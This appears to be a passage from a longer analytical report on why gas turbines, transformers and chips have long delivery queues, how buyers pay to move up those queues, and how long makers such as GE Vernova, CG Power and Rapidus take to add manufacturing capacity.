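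Still, a typical Western buyer would save less than 48 months by ordering from Asia, because that figure compares a usual wait with the longest one. A utility may also have to prequalify the factory, and tariffs or security rules may exclude some suppliers. For a buyer without these obstacles, the figures suggest that much of the Western lead time comes from queues at particular factories rather than a shortage everywhere.

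GE Vernova is already using the difference between regional queues. In the first half of 2026 it booked $800 million of transformer orders from American customers that its factories around the world will fill. Strazik said the company could not do this before it took full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec. If other makers do the same, regional queues should become more alike, and customers outside the United States may wait longer.

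### Queues at the parts suppliers

A maker's backlog does not include the orders that its suppliers hold. GE Vernova's planned increase to 24 GW in 2028 depends on castings and forgings that should arrive in 2027, and Strazik named both these parts and new machines as the basis for the growth. If the foundries fall behind, output will not rise as the table assumes, and the wait will move towards the figure for 20 GW a year.

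Bushings, the last parts to arrive in the transformer schedule, also have an order queue. In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to buy its supplier Trench, which makes bushings and other high-voltage parts. According to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*, Trench has yearly revenue of $1.4 billion and a backlog of nearly $5 billion, some of it booked for the 2030s. At that revenue, the backlog is about three and a half years of work, or about three if revenue grows by 10% a year.

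A new customer might not have to wait that long for a bushing, because not all of the $5 billion is ahead of a new order. Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026) quotes Strazik as saying that it includes framework agreements, under which a customer typically fixes terms for several years of purchases and orders the goods as needed. But even part of this queue matters to a buyer who has paid for the first place in a transformer factory. The supplier's queue runs at the same time as the transformer maker's, so it adds no delay while the maker's queue is longer, but it does once the buyer skips the maker's queue.

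### Why makers let the queue grow

A queue of nearly five years suggests that the price is too low. Suppose a machine costs $100 million and each year of waiting costs the buyer $10 million in lost business. A three-year wait then costs the buyer as much as a $30 million surcharge, but the maker doesn't receive the money. If the maker could deliver immediately and charge $130 million, the buyer would be no worse off and the maker would receive $30 million more.

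In a 1983 paper on delivery lags, the economist Dennis Carlton treated the wait as something buyers weigh along with the price, so a market can balance supply and demand through either. Turbine makers have used both price and waiting time. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% above that of 2025, partly because it is selling more aeroderivatives and more of the equipment around the turbine. Yet the gigawatts under contract roughly doubled in the year to September 2026, so even a large price increase did not clear the queue.

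A higher price shortens the queue only slowly, because it discourages new customers but doesn't remove those who have already signed. If GE Vernova set a price so high that nobody ordered for a year, the wait would fall by about one year. No price could cut a 4.8-year queue to one year by next spring unless the company also paid customers to cancel their orders.

Many buyers at the back of the queue may also lose little by waiting. A power station needs a site, a pipeline, a grid connection and a construction firm, and Strazik says customers are still securing construction capacity for the early 2030s. A buyer who couldn't install a turbine before 2031 would not pay extra to have one in 2028. Waiting costs her almost nothing, compared with $10 million a year in the example.

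The queue also provides the maker with cash. GE Vernova had free cash flow of $5.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, much of which it attributes to down payments on orders and reservations. Customers are in effect lending it money, which it is using to expand. A full order book lets it hire and train workers early, order castings years ahead and keep its machines busy if demand drops. Turbine makers have reason to value that protection, since the American boom in gas power around 2000 ended in cancelled orders and idle factories.

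Finally, each turbine brings years of paid maintenance, and almost half of GE Vernova's backlog is service work. A maker that charges the highest price the market will bear today may lose a customer, and the service income that customer would bring, to a competitor. High prices would also attract makers of smaller generators, whose future output Strazik finds harder to predict than that of the large turbine makers. The size of these effects is hard to judge, but they all give makers a reason to charge somewhat less than the price that would clear the queue.

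Strazik expects the supply of heavy-duty turbines to roughly match demand over the next five to six years. If he is right, the queue will stop growing but will not get shorter, because new orders will replace the turbines shipped. The wait would fall only if GE Vernova's customers signed for less than 7.5 GW a quarter for some time. In December, the company expected to sign 15 to 20 GW in the last quarter of 2026.

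## Paying to move up the queue

GE Vernova has raised its prices, but a customer who signed in September 2026 would still wait until about mid-2031 for a turbine. To get it sooner from existing factories, the customer needs a production slot that would otherwise go to another buyer. Buyers can get one in several ways, which differ in cost and in whose approval they need.

### Slot reservations

A slot reservation lets a buyer join the queue before she is ready to sign a firm order. Suppose a developer needs 18 months to secure a site, a gas pipeline and a loan. If she reserves a turbine on the first day, she waits in the queue during those 18 months instead of after them, so she gets the turbine up to 18 months sooner. Her reservation puts everyone who signs an order in the meantime one place further back.

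According to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*, Siemens Energy's customers typically pay 10% to 15% of a turbine's price to hold a slot for about six months, and more than 90% of reservations become contracts. On a $100 million machine, the deposit is $10 million to $15 million. If it counts towards the price and one project in ten falls through, the average loss is $1 million to $1.5 million plus interest. A year of waiting cost the buyer in the earlier example $10 million, so reserving early is worthwhile for almost any developer. When most developers do it, however, none of them gets far ahead of the others in the queue. GE Vernova's reservations grew from 29 to 43 GW in the last quarter of 2025, twice the growth in its firm orders, according to the call transcript at MarketBeat (2026).

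A buyer may have to pay a deposit before the price is agreed. Root's *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* reports that Maxim Power, a Canadian electricity producer, agreed to pay GE Vernova a non-refundable deposit for a large turbine and negotiate the price later. Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* quotes Strazik as saying that prices in reservations were 10 to 20 points above those in the existing backlog.

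Maritime Electric's *Slot Reservation Agreement*, an unsigned draft, shows how one-sided the terms can be. The Canadian utility would pay the American company ProEnergy a deposit of $6.24 million within two business days to reserve two turbines of about 50 MW each. It could not negotiate with any other maker until 15 June 2026. If the two sides had not signed a purchase contract by then, for whatever reason, the utility would lose the deposit and owe another $6.24 million. ProEnergy would not guarantee a delivery date, and if it cancelled, it would only have to return the deposit. It could therefore give the slot to a richer buyer before the purchase contract was signed.

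Reservations also let a buyer choose between queues. In June 2026 Siemens Energy had sold its output up to fiscal 2028 and still had slots for 2029 and 2030, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). A month later, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031. A buyer who could use either company's turbine might have saved a year or two by choosing Siemens Energy, though those slots were filling fast.

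### Buying another customer's place

Modern Power Systems' *Demand prompts marriages of convenience* reports that traders bought and sold turbines still on order during an earlier boom, presumably the one around 2000. Suppose the holder of a 2028 place sells it and rejoins the queue for 2031. If each year of delay costs him $10 million, he will want at least $30 million. A buyer who loses $100 million a year by waiting would gladly pay that to get her turbine three years sooner.

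Some holders would sell for much less because their projects have failed. If such a holder cancelled, everyone behind him would move up one place. If he sells, the buyer gets the whole benefit and the others stay where they are.

The maker can usually block the sale of a slot. In the ProEnergy draft, a transfer without the maker's written consent has no effect. A maker may prefer to take back an abandoned slot and sell it at today's higher price. The turbine also has to suit the new owner. Large turbines for Europe's 50 Hz grids and America's 60 Hz grids are different models, so a slot for one may be useless to a buyer who needs the other.

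Hallador, an American power company, avoided the queue by buying existing, never-fired turbine equipment when the big makers were offering new units for late 2028 at the earliest (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). This is quicker than buying a place in the queue, but it depends on machines left over from other projects.

### Framework agreements and standard designs

Some framework agreements also commit the maker to hold production capacity for a customer that has not yet settled all its projects. GE Vernova announced such an alliance with the American utility Xcel Energy, which reserved five gas turbines and signed a further agreement for several gigawatts of capacity. The customer gives up the chance to look for a better price, and the maker can turn down any company too small to promise steady orders. Most of the time saved comes from reserving places in the queue early, so later customers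 wait longer.

Some of the saving is real, however, because a repeat order can reuse a design. For the 300 MVA transformer, this saves up to 42 days, but only if the design work would take longer than the wait in the queue.

Any buyer can get the same saving by accepting the maker's standard design, as the ProEnergy draft assumes buyers will. A standard transformer fits the buyer's needs less closely, so it may waste more electricity over its life or take up more space, and the buyer's engineers or the grid operator may reject it. Standard products are also interchangeable, so when one customer drops out, the maker can give the half-built machine to the next one. Transformer factories can rarely do this because they seldom repeat a design. If standard designs also reduce set-ups and engineering hours, the factory can finish more units a year, which shortens the wait for everyone.

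### Prepaying a supplier or buying it

Apple announced in November 2005 that it had secured flash memory through 2010 from five makers and would prepay $1.25 billion for it. The money gave Apple a claim on memory that the makers would otherwise have sold to others. A supplier can refuse such an offer, and it has less reason to accept one when it already has plenty of cash. If a buyer pays $100 million three years early and interest rates are 5%, the supplier gains about $15 million, so prepaying works like a price increase of that size. (If the supplier spends the money on new capacity, output does rise, but only after the expansion time.)

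Prepayment may be most useful for parts such as bushings, where it could cost far less than a delay to the whole transformer.

A company that buys a supplier controls all the unsold places in that supplier's queue. GE Vernova agreed to pay $5.3 billion for the half of the transformer maker Prolec that it did not own. According to Utility Dive, the deal ended a contract with its partner that had largely kept GE Vernova from selling transformers in North America. The $9 billion price of the bushing maker Trench is more than six times its yearly revenue, though the buyer also gets a business it can keep or resell.

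An acquisition is slow, too. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* reports that GE Vernova expects to complete the Trench purchase only late in 2027, more than a year after announcing it. The owners can refuse to sell, and competition authorities and governments that review foreign investment can block the deal. The new owner also takes on the existing contracts, so if it puts its own orders first, it has to pay damages to the customers already in the queue, who then wait longer.

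### Government priority orders

The Defense Production Act, an American law of 1950, allows the president to put some orders ahead of others for national defence. Under US Department of Commerce rules, orders rated DO go before unrated orders, and orders rated DX go before both. If a factory would otherwise miss the delivery date of a rated order, it must delay unrated ones, even if that means handing over goods that are half finished or ready to ship for another customer.

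A company generally has to accept a rated order and may not charge more for it than for a comparable unrated one. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a company with a DO order for a navigation system has to order the semiconductors with the same rating. The parts orders then move up the suppliers' queues too, which a payment to the final maker does not achieve.

The rules also limit what a rating can achieve:

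- The order needs a specific delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count as one.
- The buyer may not ask for more than she needs, or sooner than she needs it.
- Orders with the same rating wait behind each other in order of delivery date.
- A supplier that cannot meet the date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.
- Without special authority, nobody can use a rating to get machinery for making production equipment or materials for expanding a plant.

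Only the government can authorise a priority rating under the Defense Production Act, and it does so for approved programmes, so a private buyer can't purchase one. In March 2026 an executive order gave the Energy Department direct authority over these priorities for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. The president's April 2026 determinations on grid equipment use another part of the Act, which lets the government finance new capacity, but it was not clear where the money would come from.

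A priority order can delay other customers' orders, as happened with Tepezza, then the only approved treatment for thyroid eye disease, which can cause double vision and bulging eyes. The drug's owner, Horizon Therapeutics, paid Catalent to turn the drug substance into the finished product. In December 2020, government orders under the Act put COVID-19 vaccines first at Catalent, and Horizon announced that it had lost December slots that Catalent had guaranteed by contract. About 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*.

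It is unclear how much time the order saved for the vaccine, because that depends on when Catalent would next have had a free slot. The Tepezza shortage ended when the American drug regulator allowed Horizon to make more vials in each slot, as Eyewire's *Horizon Therapeutics to Resupply Market With Tepezza* reports. Horizon therefore did not need a better place in the queue.

### Who waits instead

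Most of these methods leave total output unchanged, so one customer's shorter wait makes other waits longer. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would take 6.1 years to clear its queue of 122 GW. If a buyer of 1 GW goes to the front instead of the back, she gets her turbines 6.1 years sooner. The factory spends 18 days on her order, so everyone else gets their turbines 18 days later. She gains 1 GW × 6.1 years = 6.1 gigawatt-years, and the others together lose 122 GW × 0.05 years = 6.1 gigawatt-years.

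A buyer of 100 GW who moves up the queue avoids 610 gigawatt-years of waiting and adds the same amount for the other customers, each of whom waits five years longer.

The sum treats every year of delay as equally bad, but a developer whose site will not be ready until 2032 loses nothing by swapping a 2030 place for a 2032 one. Queue-jumping can also reduce output, as Intel's urgent orders did.

### The limit for a large order

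Priority can remove the wait behind other customers, but a large order also has to wait for itself. If the factory starts every unit after the order arrives, the time until the last one is finished is at least

T = P + N ÷ (s × R)

where P is the process time of one unit, N is the size of the order, R is the factory's yearly output, and s is the share of that output that goes to this buyer. The factory starts s × R of her units a year, so it starts the last one after N ÷ (s × R) years and finishes it P later.

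The table is based on a guess that a large turbine takes one year to build, including its castings and forgings. The first two columns of results use GE Vernova's 20 GW a year. The last uses 115 GW a year for all makers combined, the midpoint of the 110 to 120 GW that Siemens Energy expects to be installed worldwide each year in the coming years. That is generous, because factories do not yet produce that much.

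| Share of output (s) | 1 GW from GE Vernova | 100 GW from GE Vernova | 100 GW from all makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | 101 years | 18 years |
| 25% | 1.2 years | 21 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 1.1 years | 11 years | 2.7 years |
| 100% | 1.05 years | 6 years | 1.9 years |

For the small order, raising its share of GE Vernova's output from 5% to 25% saves almost ten months. Raising it from 25% to 100% saves less than two more and stops every other customer's work. Paying for a larger share stops helping much once N ÷ (s × R) is shorter than P, which for 1 GW happens at a share of 5%. Above that share, most of the lead time is process time, which buying more places in the queue does not shorten.

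For the large order, paying more shortens the wait until the buyer is getting 100% of GE Vernova's output. Even then, she waits six years, five of them for production. If the company's output grows as planned, those five years shrink to a little under four. Apart from that growth, she can shorten the wait only by buying from all the makers at once or paying for new factories.

A buyer can get turbines sooner than the formula predicts by taking over ones that the factory has already started. By Little's law, a factory that makes 20 GW a year and takes a year to build each turbine has about 20 GW under construction. An order for 1 GW could be filled entirely with turbines that are almost finished, and the buyer might have them within weeks if they suited her site. For the 100 GW order, this saves at most the one year of process time.

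### Why sellers hold back

The share s depends on the seller as well as the buyer's money. The most obvious obstacle is the seller's contracts with other customers. Makers of heavy equipment usually owe compensation for late delivery, often up to a cap. If the cap is 10% of the price, a maker owes at most $10 million for delaying a $100 million turbine. A very rich buyer could easily cover that, so compensation alone would probably not stop her.

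The loss of other customers is harder to cover with a higher price. Siemens Energy could have given more capacity to data-centre customers willing to pay extra for faster delivery, but it kept some for utilities and national power programmes. Data centres make up about 25% of its turbine demand and conventional customers such as utilities about 60%, and the company wants to keep that balance. "No business grows all the time," said Karim Amin, who runs its gas business, according to SupplyChainBrain. Siemens Energy also expects around €35 billion of service work over more than 20 years from 87 GW of recent orders, or about €400 million per gigawatt. A buyer who wants turbines only until the grid connection arrives would bring much less service work.

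Still, large buyers do get faster delivery. Tobias Hang, Siemens Energy's head of investor relations, said that customers were paying a premium for speed and that prices were particularly strong for data centres, according to S&P Global. The company did not say how many months the premium saves. The refusal was therefore partial, and Siemens Energy limited the share these customers could have.

Antitrust law probably does little to stop a buyer from paying more. In 2007 the US Supreme Court decided a case in which a sawmill accused the timber company Weyerhaeuser of overpaying for logs to drive it out of business. The court ruled that the sawmill had to show that the high bids made Weyerhaeuser sell its lumber below cost, and that Weyerhaeuser was likely to recover the loss later. A plaintiff could rarely show this about a buyer who wants turbines for her own use. The law matters more if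 she tries to buy the turbine makers.

Governments can also stop a sale directly. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to send certain advanced AI chips to China, however much the buyer offers. A maker that sold all its turbines to one customer would attract political attention. Germany, for example, was planning auctions for 9 GW of new gas power stations in 2026, and the bidders need turbines. The US government could use priority ratings to put utilities ahead of the rich buyer, and the maker could not charge the utilities extra.

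Siemens Energy allows all data centres together 25% of its output, so a single buyer would probably struggle to get even that share from one maker. Even with 25% of every maker's output, a buyer would need about four and a half years to get 100 GW of turbines.

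## How long it takes to add manufacturing capacity

If a buyer wants 100 GW of gas turbines sooner than existing factories can deliver them, her lead time includes the time it takes to add capacity. Adding capacity can take under two years when a company puts more machines into a factory it already runs, and over four when a new company has to learn a difficult process.

### The steps and how they overlap

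A company adding capacity must usually choose a site, draw up plans, get permits, put up the building, buy and install machines, and hire and train workers. The next stage is qualification, in which the company makes the factory's first products, tests them and shows customers the results. Output rises to its normal level over the following months, a period engineers call the ramp.

The table gives a timetable for a hypothetical transformer factory. The durations are guesses, except the two years for the machines, which is the low end of the range the Hitachi Energy executive gave for transformer machinery.

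| Step | Months | Can start when |
|---|---|---|
| Site and drawings | 6 | the company has decided |
| Permits | 4 | the drawings are ready |
| Building | 12 | the permits arrive |
| Machines, from order to delivery | 24 | the drawings are ready |
| Installing the machines | 4 | building and machines are both there |
| Hiring and training | 12 | any time, if an older factory can train people |
| Qualification, with the first transformers | 6 | machines and workers are ready |
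| Ramp | 12 | customers accept the first transformers |

The first transformers are ready for sale after 6 + 24 + 4 + 6 = 40 months, and the factory reaches normal output a year later. The building is finished in month 22 and stands empty for eight months until the machines arrive, so faster permits would not bring the first sale forward. If the company paid the machine makers for an earlier place in the queue and got its machines in 12 months instead of 24, it would save only eight months, because the machines would then have to wait for the building. If the machines took four years, the first sale would come after more than five years.

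Companies can overlap more steps by taking risks. Ordering the machines on the first day, before the drawings are ready, would save six months here, but some machines might not fit the final plan. Companies can train new workers during construction only if they have somewhere to train them, which favours those that already run a similar factory.

### GE Vernova: more machines in the same building

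Around the end of 2024, GE Vernova set out to raise its output of heavy-duty turbines from about 48 a year to between 70 and 80, which together with its smaller turbines comes to about 20 GW a year. Chief executive Scott Strazik told investors in December 2025 that the plant in Greenville, South Carolina, was getting 200 new machines that year and 200 more in 2026, according to the company's transcript. GE Vernova (2026) reports that it had installed 325 machines in its gas turbine factories by July 2026. Shipments then rose from 3 GW in the second quarter to about 5 GW in the third. The expansion took a little over a year and a half, without a new site or main building.

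The company hired workers about a year before it needed them and had them learn beside experienced staff. The new workers produced little in that time, so the company was paying for capacity it could not yet use.

Half of the next increase, from 20 to 24 GW a year, should come from a factory in Belfort, France, that already had spare capacity. Without new investment, it will make about 22 older 90 MW turbines a year, or 2 GW. This model is less fuel-efficient than newer ones, which is probably why the factory had spare capacity during a shortage. The other 2 GW should come from Greenville, where a new labour contract lets the company schedule normal shifts on Saturdays and Sundays. Factory machines that run seven days a week instead of five can work up to 40% more hours.

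GE Vernova does not expect to reach 24 GW until 2028. By the end of 2026 it should have about 400 new machines in place, which Strazik said would largely be enough for the growth in 2028 as well. The castings and forgings for that growth arrive in 2027, so their supply seems to set the schedule. To reach the 30 GW it plans for 2030, the company will need more machines, which it expects to fit in its existing factories.

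GE Vernova planned to increase its output of one kind of switchgear from about 9,000 units in 2025 to 10,500 in 2026, about 17% more, by adding shifts, automating some work and reducing wasted work.

### New transformer factories

CG Power, an Indian manufacturer, held a ground-breaking ceremony for a new transformer factory in Sehore in August 2025 and rolled out its first transformer in September 2026. Its chief executive put the time at 13 to 14 months, according to Outlook Business' *MP*. An ordinary large transformer takes about five months to design and build, or a little over three if the design exists, so workers must have been winding coils in Sehore within about ten months of the ceremony.

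The factory was far from finished when it shipped its first transformer. Financial Express' *Power grid booster* gives its initial capacity as 10,000 MVA a year and its planned capacity as 45,000 MVA, which the company will reach in phases. The 35 transformers a month that both reports mention must refer to the full plan, because 420 a year would average 107 MVA each at 45,000 MVA but only 24 MVA at 10,000 MVA. The initial capacity is enough for about 33 transformers of 300 MVA a year.

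CG Power has made electrical equipment for nearly nine decades and has 22 factories in India, so it could bring in trained people and existing designs. The 14 months also start at the ground-breaking rather than the decision to build. If transformer machinery takes two to four years to arrive, the company must have ordered it well before the ground-breaking, found suppliers with shorter queues or moved some machines from other plants.

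Other projects suggest that 14 months is fast but not exceptional. In Chennai, the British company Wilson Power Solutions went from laying the foundation to trial production in under 14 months, according to DT Next's *UK's Wilson Power sets up a £23 mn transformer unit in Chennai*, though its transformers only go up to 80 MVA. GameChange Energy (2026) broke ground in Mumbai in August 2026 on a factory for units of up to 300 MVA and plans to start production in the first quarter of 2028, about a year and a half later. It is already taking orders, so the factory will have an order queue before production starts.

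Hitachi Energy's project in Virginia is slower. The company announced the factory in September 2025 and began construction nine months later, in June 2026 (Pattanaik, 2026, *Hitachi Energy begins construction of US power transformer facility*). The factory will open in 2028, between 28 and 39 months after the announcement.

Customers may not accept a new factory as a supplier even after it has built a transformer. The prequalification that DOE describes can take several years, and an American utility may want to see a new plant's transformers in service before ordering one. Unlike a new company, Hitachi Energy and CG Power can point to their older factories.

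### Rapidus: a finished fab that cannot yet make chips

Rapidus put up its fab quickly, but the process it needs to run there is taking far longer.

| Milestone | Date | Months after ground-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-breaking | September 2023 | 0 |
| Delivery of the first EUV machine | December 2024 | 15 |
| First EUV exposure of a wafer | April 2025 | 19 |
| First working 2nm transistors | July 2025 | 22 |
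| Planned mass production, simpler chips | October 2027 to March 2028 | 49 to 54 |
| Planned mass production, AI chips | April 2028 or later | 55 or more |

Rapidus's EUV machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns, arrived while the fab was still under construction (Rapidus, 2024), so the company was installing machines while builders finished the rest. Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said that nobody in the world had previously gone from delivery to a successful exposure in three months (TrendForce, 2025). By June 2025 the company had connected more than 200 machines, according to DQIndia's *Rapidus achieves significant milestone with prototyping of 2nm GAA transistors*.

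Training also overlapped with construction. When work on the site began, Rapidus was already sending researchers to a centre in Albany, New York, to develop the process with IBM, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus breaks ground on semiconductor plant in Hokkaido* (2023). More than 150 engineers went there in 2023 and 2024, and about 80 later moved the process to Japan, according to Tom's Hardware.

Rapidus plans to start mass production at least 27 months after making its first working transistors, which is longer than it took to build the fab and get those transistors working. A processor needs billions of transistors that all work and are wired together. Chipmakers test a new process on SRAM, a kind of memory whose cells usually have six transistors each, because defects are easy to find in large blocks of identical cells. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM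 on its 2nm node* cites a Bloomberg report that the company missed a summer 2026 deadline for working SRAM and was struggling with dust in its cleanroom. The article concludes that the SRAM yield must be zero, but Bloomberg did not say whether single cells failed or only large blocks.

In December 2026 Rapidus postponed production of some of its chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. The company told CNA that advances in AI had made potential customers more demanding (*Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*). The Japanese newspaper Nikkei took the delay as a sign of technical difficulties and expected the biggest orders to be for the postponed AI chips, according to Alto Adige's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026). Both explanations may be true, since a process that has problems with simple chips will have more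 problems with demanding ones.

### How yield and output rise

Yields rise slowly even at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. Tom's Hardware gives the yield of its SRAM test chip for the 2nm generation at three dates before mass production began in late 2025. In a simple model that scatters defects at random over the wafer, the yield is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. A chip four times as large has the same yield raised to the fourth power. The table uses this to estimate the last two columns, taking TSMC's "over 50%" and similar figures as exact.

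| Date | Yield of test chip | Defects compared with April 2023 | Yield of a chip four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 50% | 100% | 6% |
| April 2024 | 80% | 32% | 41% |
| May 2025 | 90% | 15% | 66% |

TSMC took 25 months to remove about 85% of the defects. Engineers do this by changing a step, running wafers through and looking at the result. Rapidus estimates that a wafer takes about 120 days to go through the whole process at this generation, so only six full trials fit one after another into 25 months. At the 50 days Rapidus wants for its own fab, 15 would fit, so a shorter cycle time could speed up learning as well as delivery. The gain would be smaller than this difference in trials, because fabs also run many trials in parallel and test some steps separately.

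The number of wafers has to rise as well. If Rapidus raises output steadily from its planned 6,000 wafers a month to 25,000 over the first year, it makes 186,000 wafers that year instead of the 300,000 it would make at full speed. If the yield also rises from 41% to 66% over the same year, the fab makes only a little over half as many good chips as it would in a year at full speed and 66% yield.

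Production of transformers and turbines ramps up more smoothly because the maker can test and repair each unit. A new winding crew may work slowly at first and produce more units that fail tests, but the factory rarely has to scrap half of its output.

### Machines and materials have queues too

Demand for production machines swings much more than demand for the goods they make. Suppose an industry has 1,000 machines that last 20 years, so it replaces 50 a year. If it grows by 10% in one year, it needs 100 additional machines, and orders jump from 50 to 150. A supplier that can build 60 machines a year then has two and a half years of work. Its managers know that orders will fall back to about 55 afterwards, so they have little reason to enlarge their factory.

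Materials can also limit how quickly manufacturers add capacity. Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, which few mills can make. The United States has one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs. After rolling, the steel spends days in a furnace while its crystals grow in the right direction, so a mill needs more furnaces as well as more raw steel to increase output.

Expanding transformer production can require new capacity at earlier stages of the supply chain. Transformer makers that expand need more of the pressboard used inside transformers, and in November 2026 Hitachi Energy announced a pressboard factory in Ontario. The project costs over $330 million and should be complete by 2028, according to Evertiq's *Hitachi Energy invests over $330M in transformer insulation factory* (2026). That factory needs heavy heated presses to turn wet sheets of fibre into board, and the makers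 of such presses build to order and have queues of their own.

A manufacturer and its supplier can expand at the same time, so their lead times need not add up. Suppose the invented transformer factory above needs pressboard in month 34 for its first transformers, and a new pressboard factory takes 30 months, including 18 for the presses. If both companies decide to build on the same day, the pressboard is ready four months early. If the pressboard company waits for a firm order, and the transformer maker places it only when its own machines arrive in month 30, the pressboard comes in month 60 and the transformer factory stands idle for more than two years. Hitachi Energy makes both products, so it can decide on both expansions at once. GE Vernova bought a parts business from its supplier Woodward, and Strazik said he wanted more small deals that give the company control over its supply chain.

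A buyer with a lot of money could get the same result by placing orders at every level on the first day. She would have to know which machines each supplier lacks, and she would lose money on any orders that proved unnecessary.

### The decision to wait

Manufacturers sometimes delay expansion because they doubt that demand will last. In October 2025, Strazik did not yet think expanding beyond 20 GW a year was justified, Utility Dive reported, although customers had already signed for more than three years of output at that rate. In December he announced a path to 24 GW, and in July 2026 a target of 30 GW for 2030. If the company had set the 30 GW target in October 2025 and the work took just as long, it could have reached that output about nine months earlier.

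The caution is not due to a lack of money. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova spent a combined $1.4 billion on research and equipment and returned about $4 billion to shareholders.

Delaying an expansion can make sense even when it looks profitable. Suppose a new production line costs $500 million and earns $100 million a year above its running costs while demand is high. High demand is equally likely to last three years or ten after the line opens, and the manufacturer will know which a year from now. The table shows the profit or loss in millions of dollars, ignoring interest.

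| The maker's choice | Boom lasts 3 years | Boom lasts 10 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −200 | +500 | +150 |
| Wait a year, then build only if the boom will last | 0 | +400 | +200 |
| Build now, with a buyer who guarantees five years of earnings | 0 | +500 | +250 |

Building now makes money on average, but waiting makes more because it avoids the loss if the boom is short. With the guarantee, building now makes more than waiting. The guarantee costs the buyer $200 million if the boom is short and nothing if it is long, or $100 million on average, and she gets the capacity a year earlier. That price would be cheap for a buyer who loses $100 million for each year she waits for one turbine.

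Deposits and early orders already reduce part of the risk of adding capacity, and GE Vernova will probably have sold most of its output through 2030 before it reaches 30 GW. Demand could still fall after 2031, when the production machines will have many years of use left. Overhauls of the turbines now on order reduce that risk, but a buyer could remove it by promising to buy turbines, or pay for idle machines, until the mid-2030s.

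An analyst on the July call recalled the company saying that it might add capacity once orders and reservations passed about five times its yearly output. At 20 GW a year, that threshold is 100 GW, which orders and reservations had reached by the end of March 2026. At 30 GW a year, it is 150 GW, well above the 122 GW under contract at the end of September 2026. A company that follows such a rule expands only when its queue is about five years long, so the wait is unlikely to become short while the boom lasts.

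A loan guarantee can help a company decide to build, but it doesn't shorten the steps after that decision. Japan's government has planned about ¥2.9 trillion of support for Rapidus and is considering guaranteeing ¥550 billion of loans in case the market changes unexpectedly. Rapidus could therefore build without a commitment from any large customer, but it still had to develop a working memory cell.

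### Studies of building times

In a 1960 survey of companies, Thomas Mayer found that plants took an average of 21 months from the decision to invest to completion, weighted by project size. Petya Koeva's *The Facts About Time-to-Build*, a 2000 International Monetary Fund working paper, used public reports on new plants of listed American companies. Construction took about two years in most industries, ranging from 13 months in the rubber industry to 86 months for utilities, whose plants then included nuclear power stations.

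*No Permits, No Fabs*, John VerWey's 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses an industry database of 635 fabs that companies began to build between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or a little over 22 months. It was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. American fabs also took longer to build over time, averaging 918 days in the 2010s. VerWey attributes much of the delay to permits and environmental reviews, but the later fabs were also larger and more complicated, and his averages cannot separate these effects.

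Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, more recently estimated that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Its work gives it good knowledge of construction times, but also a reason to blame regulators rather than builders for delays.

These averages probably make expansion look faster than it is for an investor starting today. They leave out plants that companies abandoned, and they include delayed projects only once those are finished. They also count from the start of construction, which leaves out the months before it, such as the nine at Hitachi Energy's site in Virginia. Most of the companies also already knew how to make the product.

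| Project | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, Sehore | ground-breaking | first transformer | 13 to 14 |
| Transformers, Mumbai | ground-breaking | production (planned) | 16 to 19 |
| Turbines, GE Vernova | plan for 20 GW a year | output at that rate | about 20 |
| Average fab, 1990 to 2020 | start of construction | production | 22 |
| TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan | start of construction | mass production | 32 |
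| Rapidus, simpler chips | ground-breaking | mass production (planned) | 49 to 54 |

TSMC's Kumamoto fab makes older kinds of chips that the company had already made elsewhere for years. Rapidus needs 17 to 22 months longer, and most of the difference is probably the time needed to master a new process.

### Liberty ships and other fast cases

A well-known example of fast expansion is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship that American yards built during the Second World War. The first one, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery at the end of 1941. By 1943 a typical ship took around 40 days. Eighteen yards built 2,710 Liberty ships in about four years, and some of those yards had been empty land when the programme began.

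The Liberty yards saved time mainly by doing work in parallel. In an ordinary yard, workers assembled a ship piece by piece on the slipway, the sloping berth from which it was launched. The Liberty yards made large sections elsewhere, lifted them into place with cranes and welded them together. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but workers had assembled much of the ship before then.

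The government removed the reasons to wait by paying for many of the yards, ordering the ships in large numbers and giving the yards steel that civilian buyers would otherwise have used. It also kept the design, based on an existing British freighter, unchanged so that yards and suppliers could make the same parts for years.

The navy needed all the steam turbines and gears that industry could make, so the planners avoided a queue by choosing an old type of piston engine that many other companies could build. The ships were slow, at about 11 knots, but they were available. A turbine buyer today makes a similar trade-off when she accepts the older 90 MW model from Belfort.

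Economists long used the Liberty ships as a textbook case of learning by doing, in which workers get faster with each unit. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) used wartime records to show that the yards had also kept adding equipment, which explains a good part of the gain in speed. Quality fell as the work sped up, and many hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two.

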